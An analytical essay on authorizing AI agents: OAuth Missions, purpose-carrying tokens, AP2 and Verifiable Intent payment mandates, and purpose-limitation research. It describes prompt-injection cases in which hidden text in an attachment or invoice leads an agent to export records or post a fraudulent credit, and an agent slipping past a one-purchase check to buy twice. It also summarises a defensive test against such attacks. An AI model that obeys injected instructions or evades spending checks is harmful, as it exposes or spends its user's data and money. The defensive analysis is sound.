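Two authorization servers may derive different permissions from the same Mission Intent. For "reconcile the July-September accounts", one might allow `invoices.read` and another `invoices.*`, which covers every action whose name begins with `invoices.`, possibly including `invoices.delete`. Both would follow the rules, although the second server would have to tell the owner how broad the permission is.

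McGuinness replies that OAuth servers already grant different access for the same scope. He standardises the form of the resulting Authority Set so that services can read and enforce it wherever it came from. The server must also record which version of its policy it used and should let auditors inspect that policy.

The agent's request determines how repeatable the step is. If the agent includes its own detailed proposal for the server to trim, the same proposal under the same policy must always produce the same Authority Set. If the server works from free text, perhaps with a language model, McGuinness accepts that the result may vary, but the server should disclose this and keep its inputs for later review. He recommends trimming a proposal wherever different companies' systems must produce the same result.

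That recommendation is sensible, but it gives the task a smaller role. The agent writes the list of permissions, the server cuts it down, and the task serves mainly as an explanation on the consent page. The recommendation also gives the hard part back to the agent. *Open World OAuth Still Needs Mission Shaping* points out that a general-purpose agent has to turn an approved intention into properly limited requests to tools and services it doesn't know.

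The shop owner can tolerate the variation as long as she reads the permissions, because she approves the result and not the method. It is a bigger problem if the job also involves her bank and email provider. She could give all three the same goal, receive three Authority Sets of different breadth, and have little idea which is normal. McGuinness mentions a registry of standard task types with matching permissions as future work. Bookkeeping would be a good trade to try it in, because thousands of businesses need much the same thing.

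### Many small Missions or one large one

McGuinness advises giving an agent a separate Mission for each concrete task, rather than one broad Mission that covers unrelated tasks. If an attacker takes over one Mission, the damage stays within that task. Narrow Missions also make the record more useful, because an auditor can check the agent's actions against "reconcile the third quarter", whereas nearly any action would fit "help with the business".

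The burden falls on the person who approves. The shop owner could manage four bookkeeping Missions a year. But suppose she also gives a general assistant six jobs a day, each with several steps. A Mission for each job would require 2,190 approvals a year, about nine times the 243 renewal requests that seemed excessive for her twelve agents. She would be back to approving jobs one by one, which standing consent was supposed to replace.

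Some permissions also have no natural end, such as permission to sort incoming mail. McGuinness's rule on scope is only a recommendation, so a server could accept a Mission with the goal "sort my mail" and an end date ten years away. The Mission's identifier would then link ten years of unrelated activity, and the approval would differ little from an ordinary long-lived grant.

For open-ended tasks, McGuinness suggests limits that apply to every object the agent may encounter. His example is an agent that reconciles a customer's ledger without knowing in advance which invoices it will find. The server can restrict the agent to that customer's records, allow it only to read and take a few named actions, cap the amounts and set a fixed period. It shouldn't try to list the invoices. The service or the second layer checks each one against those limits as it comes up.

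This is good advice when the owner knows the kind of action but not the specific items. It also answers part of the complaint about Alice's picnic, because a common definition of `max_amount` lets several services interpret her $100 limit the same way. The common constraints don't include "within ten miles", so each service would still define that limit itself.

Such limits approximate the task, so they can exclude records the agent needs and admit records it doesn't. A supplier who delivers in September may send the invoice on 2 October. The agent needs that invoice to reconcile the quarter, but the date constraint excludes it. The same constraint admits hundreds of July invoices that have long since been settled and checked. The method also can't anticipate a different kind of action. If the agent finds that a receipt is missing and has to email the supplier, it needs a new approval because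 the Authority Set doesn't cover email. That interruption seems reasonable, since contacting outsiders goes beyond what the owner agreed to.

### Putting the purpose in the token

Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, takes a more direct route and writes the task into the access token. This is also an individual draft. Version 01 dates from February 2026, with an expiry date of 11 August. For the shop, the relevant claims could be:

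```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "q3-accounts",
    "purpose": "reconcile_quarterly_accounts",
    "data_sensitivity": "confidential",
    "created_by": "shop-owner-4471"
  },
  "capabilities": [
    {
      "action": "invoices.read",
      "constraints": { "max_requests_per_hour": 50 }
    }
  ],
  "oversight": {
    "requires_human_approval_for": ["corrections.post"]
  }
}
```

Other claims describe the agent and any delegation, provide identifiers for logging, and specify the permitted network, time or place. Cruz requires services to evaluate the added claims before allowing an operation.

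The accounting service can therefore read the purpose without querying the authorization server. If it offers an export for mailing lists, it could refuse that export to any token marked for reconciliation. A Mission token carries only an identifier, which the service has to look up. But a readable purpose also shows every service in the chain what the owner is doing, and one such as "prepare for divorce" could reveal more than the data itself. A Mission identifier reveals less, though services that share information can still use it to link their records of the same job.

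The larger difference is where the purpose comes from. Cruz expects that agents will usually get tokens through OAuth's client credentials flow, in which a program logs in as itself and no user sees a consent page. The operator, the organisation or person that registers the agent, has authorized it beforehand. `created_by` can name the shop owner, but that doesn't show that she saw or accepted the stated purpose. In the Mission design, her approval creates the record.

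The two drafts are more similar on enforcement than they look. Cruz rules out judging whether an agent's decisions are correct. The `oversight` claim specifies that a person must approve corrections, but the service or the software that coordinates the agents is responsible for obtaining that approval. The purpose label cannot show that a particular request serves the stated purpose.

*AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) gives the task more influence over later authorizations. Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, designed AAuth separately for agents. A Mission Authority approves the agent's proposal and adds to it, and every later authorization is evaluated against the mission. If an agent with permission to reconcile accounts asked for access to the owner's mailing list, the request would have to pass that evaluation. McGuinness's server can only compare such a request with the list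 it drew up at the start. How well Hardt's approach works would depend on the quality of the evaluation, and it makes one central authority responsible for many decisions. McGuinness's article series, *Mission-Bound OAuth*, ends by questioning whether OAuth is the right place for Missions.

### Are authorization details already enough?

McGuinness says the most natural objection is that none of this needs a new object, since authorization details can hold dates and amounts and a service could add a field for the task. He replies on his blog that authorization details express authority, while a Mission governs the task that authority serves. His points are easier to assess alongside the other OAuth extensions, especially FAPI Grant Management.

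| What McGuinness finds missing in authorization details | Could another extension supply it? |
|---|---|
| A shared identifier for all tokens of one task | Yes, a grant identifier, if each task has its own grant |
| A life beyond the individual token | Mostly, because a client can query, change or revoke a grant |
| A statement of the task, separate from the permissions | Only as a field that each service defines for itself |
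| Hashes of what the person approved | No |
| A reference that several authorization servers share | No, though the Mission draft also leaves this to a companion |

McGuinness writes in the draft that a grant of this kind does not control the issuing of tokens, but this understates the grant's effect. Revoking a grant must end all its refresh tokens, so the agent can't use them to obtain further access. This achieves most of what revoking a Mission does.

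The objection is therefore about half right. A service could reproduce much of the control with one grant per task and carefully designed authorization details. But it would have to write its own rules for comparing permissions, and it would have no standard place to record the goal or evidence that the goal hadn't changed. A bank that already supports Grant Management may find it easier to add those pieces than to adopt Missions. An accounting service that has only plain scopes would have to build nearly everything either way, and the Mission draft at least offers it one set of rules to follow.

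## How do payment mandates authorize purchases in advance?

A purchase is easier to specify in advance than a quarter's bookkeeping. Suppose the shop owner's receipt printer is failing. On Monday 12 October she tells a shopping agent to buy a new one for no more than $200, from either of two suppliers, by Friday night. She is happy to wait for a price cut and doesn't want the agent to ask her again before buying. The supplier and her card company didn't see these instructions, so they need evidence that the agent may spend her money.

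A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy and within what limits. Google announced a format for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and published the current version, 0.2, in April 2026.

### Two mandates, each open or closed

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the permission into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate covers how the agent pays, and the companies that handle the money check it: the credential provider (typically a digital wallet that holds the buyer's card), the card network if one is involved, and the merchant's payment processor.

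Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase that nobody has chosen yet, while a closed mandate fixes one basket and one price. (Articles about the 2025 launch, such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, use the older names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".)

| Document | Who signs if the buyer is present | Who signs if the buyer is absent |
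|---|---|---|
| The merchant's offer, with items and total | The merchant | The merchant |
| Open mandates | Nobody, because the purchase doesn't need them | The buyer, or the agent's provider for her |
| Closed mandates | The buyer, or the agent's provider for her | The agent |

Only the open mandates in AP2 record standing consent. When the buyer is present, the process is close to an ordinary online checkout, and AP2's designers accept that such a checkout could often replace it.

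The buyer gives her approval on a screen that AP2 calls the Trusted Surface, which no language model may run. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to produce the buyer's signature. In the first, the buyer holds a digital credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts, and her wallet signs with the matching key. In the second, the company that provides the agent shows her the page and signs with its own key. This is simpler to set up, but the signature that counts as the buyer's then comes from the company whose agent is doing the shopping.

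### One purchase from instruction to settlement

For the printer, the agent could draft these open mandates, slightly simplified here:

```json
[
  {
    "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
    "constraints": [
      {
        "type": "checkout.line_items",
        "items": [{
          "id": "printer",
          "quantity": 1,
          "acceptable_items": [
            { "id": "TP-20", "title": "TP-20 receipt printer" },
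            { "id": "TP-30", "title": "TP-30 receipt printer" }
          ]
        }]
      },
      {
        "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
        "allowed": [
          { "id": "m1", "name": "Till Supplies" },
          { "id": "m2", "name": "Counter Goods" }
        ]
      }
    ],
    "exp": 1792195199
  },
  {
    "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
    "constraints": [
      { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 20000 },
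      {
        "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
        "allowed": [
          { "id": "m1", "name": "Till Supplies" },
          { "id": "m2", "name": "Counter Goods" }
        ]
      },
      {
        "type": "payment.reference",
        "conditional_transaction_id": "hash-of-the-checkout-mandate"
      }
    ],
    "exp": 1792195199
  }
]
```

The ceiling is in cents, and `exp` is one second before midnight UTC on Friday. Real open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. The purchase then proceeds as follows:

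1. The approval screen shows the owner both mandates. She confirms with a fingerprint, the screen signs them, and she closes the app.
2. On Thursday, Till Supplies cuts the price of the TP-20 to $189. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed offer.
3. The agent writes a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for this basket and signs both. Each contains a hash of the merchant's offer, so neither works for a different basket.
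4. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the owner's wallet. The wallet compares $189 with the ceiling and Till Supplies with the list of payees, then releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the two Checkout Mandates to Till Supplies, which checks the printer's identifier, the list of merchants and the hash.
6. The payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this basket, and the card issuer approves the charge.
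7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts. The money then moves between the banks through ordinary card settlement.

The wallet would reject a price of $219, Till Supplies would reject a model that isn't on the list, and both would reject the mandates on Saturday.

If a company receives a limit it doesn't recognise, it must treat the check as failed. It can then return an error that brings the owner back to approve the final basket herself. This is safer than plain OAuth, where an older server ignores structured limits it doesn't support.

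The current version of AP2's *Payment Mandate* still needs to state amounts consistently. It defines the price ceiling as a whole number of cents, and its full worked example follows that rule, with a ceiling of 20000 for a $199 purchase, one allowed merchant and an expiry after one hour. But the short example beside the definition has a ceiling of 100.50, and the budget example gives 1000.00 without a unit, so one wallet could read it as $1,000 and another as $10.

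The limit of one printer can also fail. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not use it for another purchase unless it receives a signed rejection. AP2's designers want ordinary code in the shopping app to enforce this rule because they don't trust the language model. Wallets, networks and processors may refuse overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. An agent that got past the app's check could therefore buy one printer from each supplier, and each supplier would see a valid mandate. A budget for repeated purchases needs a running total, which raises similar problems.

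Withdrawal gets little attention. If the owner finds a spare printer on Wednesday, she needs a way to cancel. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let her manage active mandates, but the specification doesn't cover whether a separate approval screen, such as her bank's app, should too. The other safeguard is a short expiry, and her mandate lasts until Friday.

### Who sees which limits

The agent must show each company only the parts of an open mandate that company needs. Selective disclosure replaces entries in the signed mandate with hashes, and the agent reveals entries individually. Till Supplies learns that the owner accepts the TP-20 and allows purchases from Till Supplies, but it doesn't learn about the TP-30 or Counter Goods. The wallet receives the price and the payee but only a hash of the basket.

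The $200 ceiling is in the Payment Mandate, so the merchant normally doesn't see it. This protects the owner, because a merchant that knew she would pay $200 would have less reason to charge $189. However, AP2 allows a merchant to process its own payments. The protection then fails, because the processor checks the Payment Mandate.

The division also has a drawback, because only the merchant, who wants the sale, checks the item against the owner's list. If Till Supplies accepted an order for an unlisted model, the wallet couldn't detect this from the hash. Somebody would have to obtain the Checkout Mandate later and repeat the check.

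### Verifiable Intent and Visa's protocol

Mastercard and Google published a second format, Verifiable Intent, in 2026. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes it as a version 0.1 draft for proving that an agent stayed within what a person delegated. According to Legal Context Protocol, the first of its three layers is a credential signed by the card issuer that links the consumer to a card and lasts about a year. The consumer signs the agent's limits in the second layer, and the third records how the agent acted under them. The chain therefore starts with the card issuer, whereas AP2 also lets the agent's provider vouch for the buyer.

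The draft defines eight types of limit that software can check, including price ranges, lists of merchants, budgets and rules for repeat purchases. An instruction like "it has to work with my till" has no value for software to compare, so it could only be included as descriptive text. Similarly, when Till Supplies checks an item entry in AP2, it matches the identifier `TP-20` and ignores the title, so the result would be the same if the title read "printer for any till".

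Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* reports that no single participant sees the full Verifiable Intent record. Companies share only the minimum data needed for a fraud check or dispute, according to Fintech News Singapore. The Paypers adds that when the buyer is absent, the merchant gets enough information to decide whether to ask for confirmation first.

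*Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* (Pico, 2026) objects that Verifiable Intent proves the cardholder authorized the agent, not that the agent deserves trust, and notes that the specification itself admits this. Although Pico is promoting a product to fill that gap, the objection is fair. The owner can rely on her wallet to check that the price is below $200, but she has to trust the agent's choice between two printers.

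Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, it uses signed web requests to show a merchant that an agent is authentic, while AP2 also conveys what the buyer authorized and on what conditions. A Visa signature could help Till Supplies decide whether to admit the agent to its site, which was the issue between Amazon and Perplexity, but it would not show that the owner had ruled out a $900 printer. A merchant could sensibly use both protocols.

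### A bad purchase within every limit

Suppose the owner's till has only an old serial port, and she told the agent in chat that the printer had to work with it. The agent listed two models, including the TP-20, which has no serial port. The owner didn't recognise either model number and approved the page. On Thursday the agent bought the TP-20 for $189, and every check passed.

The signed records can settle some disputes easily, but not this one.

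| What went wrong | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Her card was charged $219 | The payment broke the signed ceiling, so the wallet should have refused it |
| The agent ordered a model that wasn't on the list | The merchant accepted an order that it should have refused |
| The merchant sent a different printer | The delivery doesn't match the merchant's signed offer |
| The agent chose an unsuitable printer from the list | The order met every limit |

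In a dispute, an investigator verifies the mandates, recomputes the hash of the merchant's offer and matches the receipts to the closed mandates. AP2 then treats the mandates as evidence of what the user and each company saw. This slightly overstates what they prove because the signatures, like a Mission's hashes, can't show how the screen displayed the terms. The owner also never saw the final basket, since she signed the limits and the agent signed the order for the TP-20.

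The records do show that she consented on the approval screen to a list that included the TP-20, which counts against her. Her remark about the till would help her, but it isn't in either mandate. AP2 is deliberately designed to keep a buyer's conversations private, so the remark exists only in the agent provider's chat history, if the provider kept it. UCP, a shopping protocol that can carry AP2 mandates, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds, but neither was designed to protect the buyer from a poor choice.

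The records may also be hard to obtain. The wallet and the card network hold the Payment Mandate, which identifies the basket only by a hash. They must get the Checkout Mandate from the merchant or the shopping agent, both of which have an interest in the outcome. AP2 sets no rules on how long anyone must keep the Checkout Mandate.

AP2 doesn't assign the $189 loss to anyone. Its documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer and the payment processor as parties who might be accountable. Under AP2, a card network would compare the signed mandate with the complaint and make the decision, so the outcome depends on card-network rules and consumer law. US federal law, for example, treats a credit card charge as unauthorized only if whoever made it lacked actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The definition refers to a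 person, so it isn't obvious how it applies to software. But the owner had approved the purchase of this exact model, so she would probably struggle to call the charge unauthorized, and she can't complain that Till Supplies sent the wrong goods.

Her best option may be to return the printer. The merchant's signed offer can state its return terms, as the offer in AP2's worked example does. But AP2's standard checkout limits cover only items and merchants, so she had no ready-made way to require a returnable printer. If the sale was final and the agent's provider doesn't compensate her, she loses what she paid for a printer she can't use.

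I think the provider should bear the loss. Its agent turned "has to work with my till" into a list of model numbers, and it was better placed than the owner to notice the mistake. I would think differently if she had asked only for a receipt printer and then disliked the colour. Applying such a rule would require a reliable record of her original instruction. The provider could store a hash of it with the mandate, so that she could prove what she said without showing her chat to the merchant.

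### How far are these schemes in use?

Google said that more than 60 companies supported AP2 at its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, but this support doesn't mean that customers can use AP2. Its code samples simulate the payment companies, and its documentation still describes truly agentic purchases as coming "in the near future". In July 2026, Lumar, which sells website-analysis software, classed adoption as early pilots and had found no verified production deployment by an outside company.

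ATXP's *Verifiable Intent* describes a March 2026 Santander pilot of the Verifiable Intent format, in which an agent's payment cleared through Mastercard's network with nobody present. ATXP is a vendor in this market, and one pilot is weak evidence of wider use. Mastercard has announced plans to build the format into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents.

In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, received AP2 and Verifiable Intent as contributions to a future standard. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop them, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). FIDO may change both considerably.

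Other efforts overlap with this work. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a framework to let companies in a card payment see what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange that information today. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, describes an attempt to connect the existing schemes. PYMNTS (2026), in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, expects no single protocol to win. A limit the shop owner sets with one agent could then have no effect at a merchant that supports a different scheme.

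### Why payments suit this kind of consent

The owner's most important limits concern facts that the company checking the payment already sees, since every card payment has an amount, a payee and a time. The wallet can compare a price of 18900 with a limit of 20000 without interpreting her instructions or knowing why she wants a printer. In contrast, a request to read an invoice does not show how the agent will use the invoice.

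The agent can read hundreds of invoices in a minute under one token, but it can't spend money until the wallet also releases a payment token. The wallet can refuse or ask the owner to confirm, and a short delay rarely matters for a purchase.

Mistaken purchases are also easier to reverse than mistaken disclosures, since a merchant can refund $189 but nobody can undo sharing a customer list with another company. The owner can also use the ceiling to estimate the most she could lose on a single purchase.

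These advantages apply to the price, the payee and the date. They are weaker for the choice of item, because the list depends on the agent finding suitable models and the owner recognising them. They don't apply to her reasons for buying. If the agent ordered the same printer for a friend's café, the wallet would register the same $189 payment to Till Supplies.

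## Can a credential limit the purpose of an action?

Like a wallet, an accounting service has little information about the reasons behind a request. None of the credentials described so far enforces the shop owner's fourth term, that the bookkeeping agent may use what it reads only to reconcile that quarter's accounts. Missions and Cruz's tokens can state this purpose, but neither shows whether a request serves it.

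### Three meanings of "only for this purpose"

| Meaning | The owner's fourth term, read this way | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A label that the requester declares | Every request for an invoice must carry the label "reconciliation" | A request with the label "marketing", or with none |
| The goal that an action serves | The agent may open an invoice only as a step towards reconciling the quarter | Opening a July invoice to find out which customers pay late |
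| The later use of data | Whoever holds the invoice's contents may use them only for reconciliation | Copying a customer's address from the invoice into a mailing list |

The owner probably wants all three, but an agent can comply with one and break another. Suppose it opens a July invoice in October for reconciliation and labels the request accurately. In November, the company that runs the agent copies the customer's address from the invoice into a mailing list. The accounting service had no reason to refuse the request when it arrived in October.

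### Why a request doesn't reveal its purpose

The case against enforcing a purpose with a credential has three premises:

1. When the agent asks for an invoice, the accounting service sees only the request and the token that comes with it.
2. The agent can send exactly the same request for a permitted purpose or a forbidden one.
3. A check that receives the same information gives the same answer.

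*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a $50 payment to a merchant, which may settle an invoice or pay a bribe. The request is the same in either case, so a check of the request alone must allow both payments or refuse both. A technical scheme can therefore limit operations but not reasons.

A signed purpose label doesn't help, because a dishonest agent can sign "reconciliation" as easily as an honest one. A service could instead offer operations that have only one use, or look at more than the request. It could also accept that it can't judge the purpose in advance, and either control what happens to the data or investigate later.

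The problem can arise even when the agent is honest. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

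*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent whose token covers both reading and exporting records. A user asks for a summary of an attachment, and hidden text in the attachment tells the agent to export everything. If the agent obeys, the server receives a valid token with sufficient scope, so checking the token does not stop the export.

Hardy's remedy was to make whoever names a file also supply the permission to write to it. The user had no such permission for the billing file, so could not have supplied it. For agents, this means issuing a credential for each task with only the permissions it needs. A read-only token would have stopped the export. But a credential limited to the task's permissions would not have stopped the fraudulent $450 credit triggered by hidden text in an invoice, because the legitimate task needs the same permission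 to post corrections.

### Labels on data and on requests

Byun and Li's *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* attaches intended purposes to individual pieces of data. Each piece can have several permitted purposes, and a privacy officer can also explicitly prohibit a purpose. Each request declares an access purpose, and the database compares it with the intended purposes attached to the data.

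For the shop's invoices, the labels might be:

| Data | Permitted purposes | Prohibited purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice amount and date | Reconciliation, tax | None |
| Customer's name | Any business purpose | Marketing |
| Customer's email address | Sending invoices | Marketing |

An agent that declares "reconciliation" would get the amounts, dates and names but no email addresses. This is an improvement over a plain `invoices.read` scope, since the agent doesn't need the addresses. The explicit prohibition would keep the customer's name off limits for marketing even if someone later classified marketing as a business purpose.

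Labels work best when the requester doesn't choose them freely. A database can let only certain roles claim a purpose, so that a clerk in the advertising department can't claim "reconciliation". An authorization server could fix the bookkeeping agent's label when the owner approves the job. The agent then couldn't claim a different purpose to reach more data, but it could still read an invoice under its fixed label for some other reason.

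*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of policy. The first attaches purposes to data, as in the table. The second consists of rules that state who may do what, for which purpose and under which conditions. Rules can express complicated legal requirements more easily, while labels on data suit the preferences of the people the data describes. The owner's fourth term could be written either way, and the server would still compare a stated purpose with a permitted one.

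### Allowing only operations with one use

A service can avoid having to determine an agent's purpose by offering an operation that is useful only for the permitted purpose. The accounting service could compare the invoices with the bank records itself and return the differences instead of the invoices. The agent would see that the payment for invoice 1187 is $40 short, but not what the customer bought.

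Even this list has a second use, because it shows which customers haven't paid. Someone looking for late payers would find it more convenient than the invoices. If the service returned only the number of mismatches, the agent couldn't correct them.

Mittal and Thakkar examine how far cryptography can enforce such narrow operations. They distinguish the operations a secret permits from those its issuer declares as the intended use. The permitted set is sound if it contains nothing outside the intended use. Suppose a software company gives its build server a key for signing releases of one product, but the key's policy checks only that a file's name begins with the product's name. An attacker can then get a valid signature on a malicious file by giving it a matching name. The permitted set is unsound in this case, even though the signature scheme is secure by its own definition.

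Protection against using a secret outside its intended set of uses can take three forms. Confinement makes such a use computationally infeasible. Mediation relies on a trusted component to refuse it. With accountability, someone can use a secret too many times, but a later investigation identifies the holder. OAuth tokens rely on mediation, since they limit an agent only if the resource server performs its checks.

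Mittal and Thakkar's main construction is a payment token for one invoice, which pays up to $50 to one merchant within one week. An assistant can narrow it to $20 for a subcontractor, and the subcontractor can't widen it again. They prove this by showing that anyone who widened a token could also forge a digital signature or find two inputs with the same hash, assuming that both are infeasible.

They also prove that spending the token twice exposes the account it came from, using a method from older electronic cash. Each token contains a secret identity `u` and three other secret numbers, `s`, `a` and `b`. For every payment the spender computes a challenge number `d` by hashing the payment's details, and reveals two results:

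```
r1 = u × s × d + a
r2 = s × d + b
```

One payment gives the bank two equations with four unknowns, so it can't work out the identity, `u`. A second payment has a different `d`, and subtracting the results removes `a` and `b`. For example, if `u = 7`, `s = 3`, `a = 5` and `b = 2`, the results are 89 and 14 when `d = 4`, and 131 and 20 when `d = 6`. The differences are 42 and 6, and dividing 42 by 6 gives `u`, which is 7. The real scheme uses the same method with enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes guessing impractical. The bank can then trace the account that withdrew the token, even if a subcontractor spent it twice.

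These proofs assume standard cryptography. Tracing also assumes an idealised hash function and relies on the bank's log of payments. Mittal and Thakkar prove the properties separately but have not yet proved the whole combination. More importantly for the shop owner, they define "only for this purpose" as "only for these operations". They call matching those operations to what a person had in mind "a modeling obligation, not a theorem". The match is easy for a payment with a cap and a named merchant, but the owner's fourth term has no equivalent list of operations.

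### Comparing an action with a plan

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) argue in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that an action is for a purpose when it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. In their example, a physician X-rays a patient and then sends the medical record to a private practice that he owns. The rules allow him to send it for treatment but not for profit.

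An auditor models a physician's situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and a score for how far each action furthers the purpose. The best plan has the highest expected total score, with later scores counting for less. When the purpose is treatment, a diagnosis scores 12. After the X-ray, the physician has a 90% chance of being able to make the diagnosis at once. Otherwise he has to send the record to the practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time.

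Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth (I chose this rate). If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing straight away is worth 10.8, and sending the record first reduces this to 9.72, so a physician planning only for treatment would not send it.

| What the log shows | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The X-ray was clear, but the physician sent the record anyway | He was not acting only for treatment |
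| The X-ray was unclear, and he sent the record | He may have acted for treatment, for profit or for both |

The physician sends the same record to the same practice in both cases, but the auditor can treat them differently because the log also records the state of the X-ray. This partly answers the argument about identical requests. But in the second case, a physician who cared only about his fee would have done the same, so the auditor can't use the log to clear him. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with an "only for" rule.

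They require that removing the action from the plan would leave the purpose less well served. The action doesn't have to be necessary. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, neither referral is strictly necessary, although the physician has to choose one.

The owner's fourth term is an "only for" rule. With a "not for" rule, such as "not for marketing", an audit can prove compliance rather than a violation. If no marketing plan would include the agent's actions, the auditor knows that the agent obeyed. However, almost any marketing plan could include reading invoices, so this audit would usually be inconclusive as well.

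In the 2012 version of *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing report a survey of how people understand the word "purpose". The answers matched their planning account much better than an older account, under which an action is for a purpose if it helps achieve that purpose. They also say their audit method needs more work before organisations with complex policies could use it.

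The method is harder to apply to AI agents because it assumes that whoever is under audit plans well. Agents based on language models often reopen a document because they have lost track of its contents, or repeat a request that failed. An auditor who treats every unnecessary step as a violation would accuse many honest agents. Allowing ten extra readings would fix this, but it would also let a dishonest agent use those ten readings for any purpose.

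A service could ask for an agent's plan before granting access instead of reconstructing it afterwards. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* builds on the planning account and requires checking both that the user may perform the action for that purpose and that the user can still achieve the purpose. Without access to the bank records, the bookkeeping agent could not reconcile anything, so the service could refuse to show it the invoices. This would catch an agent that asks for data too early or after the job has become impossible. But a misled agent could still submit a sensible plan and follow it for the wrong reason.

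### Does a check of intent give more than an estimate?

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that nobody can verify whether an agent's actions match the user's intent, because intent has no formal definition. A system can confirm afterwards that an action stayed within its budget and used only permitted tools, but it cannot confirm that the action was what the user wanted, because nobody can inspect the user's mind. They would therefore report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate estimate for the intent, explicitly marked as uncertain. They consider the cryptography of the Verifiable Intent standard sound, but think its name risks misleading people.

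For the $450 credit, the report might read "within limits: yes" and "matches what you asked for: 60%". The system then needs a cutoff below which it stops. Bad credits get through if the cutoff is too low, but if it is too high, the owner gets so many questions that she stops reading them. Bhatia and Neuman would set the cutoff mainly by how easily someone could undo the action.

Choosing the number is still hard because user feedback is a poor guide. An owner who never notices the false credit will not complain, and the system may count her silence as evidence that the credit was right.

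Putting the estimate into a credential would make matters worse. Suppose the bookkeeping agent attaches "60%" to a token and passes it to another company's agent. The receiving agent doesn't have the owner's instructions or the reasons for the number. It can trust the number blindly, try to work out its own, or ask for the owner's messages, which would expose her private conversation. In a position paper without experiments, Bhatia and Neuman argue that a bare number is worse than none if the recipient trusts it, and that a system that can't assess the number should refuse to act on it.

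I think Bhatia and Neuman's argument is compatible with Tschantz and colleagues' formal definition of acting for a purpose, though the two seem to conflict. The definition is exact once somebody has written down the possible actions and a score for the purpose, but we can only estimate whether that score represents what the owner wants. Still, Bhatia and Neuman go too far when they say that no check against intent can be definitive. An auditor can be sure that some actions fall outside a purpose, even without being sure that any action falls inside it. For example, no reasonable reading of "reconcile the accounts" includes selling the customer list.

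### A test of checking requests against instructions

Zhu and Wang have built a system that narrows an agent's permissions to its user's current request. It works like this:

1. The server takes the user's own message, and no text from attachments, web pages or tools, as the source of authority.
2. A classifier, which can be a language model, turns the message into a short-lived certificate. This lists the permitted kinds of action, the records they may affect, and limits on their effects.
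3. The server removes any tool that the certificate doesn't justify from the list the agent sees.
4. When the agent proposes an action, the server compares it with the certificate. It can refuse, ask the user, save a draft for review, require a further check or confirmation, or carry out the action.

The certificate can only narrow the agent's existing permissions, so a bad classifier can't create new ones. But the certificate may not narrow them enough. It limits the agent to what the user asked for only if it is accurate and the server correctly predicts each action's effects.

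In their main test, Zhu and Wang ran 34 invented tasks three times with each of three open-weight models, for 306 trials in all.

| Trials | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or ambiguous requests | 198 | The system accepted 40 unsafe drafts and completed no unsafe action |
| Ordinary requests | 108 | The system completed none without review, and saved 36 as drafts |

Most of the other ordinary requests failed because the agent sent a malformed call. It is much easier to prevent unsafe actions when the agent can't complete its tasks, so the zero in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhu and Wang also didn't run the same models without the certificates. The underlying system already saved risky changes as drafts, and in a separate test with 176 scripted tasks, it completed no unsafe actions even when they turned the certificates off.

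In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the certificate had missing or weak limits, and the agent proposed a larger amount or a different effect from the one requested. In the other 16, misleading tool descriptions led to a draft that looked like an ordinary new record. When tested separately as classifiers, the same models correctly identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of tasks, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. A stronger model might do better. Stricter rules for reading the limits would have stopped all 40 unsafe drafts, but also 21 of the 36 legitimate ones, and Zhu and Wang wrote those rules after seeing the failures.

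Such a system could hide an export tool from an agent that the shop owner has asked to reconcile accounts. But Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a certificate does not prove that later uses of the data satisfy a privacy purpose.

### Controlling what happens to the data

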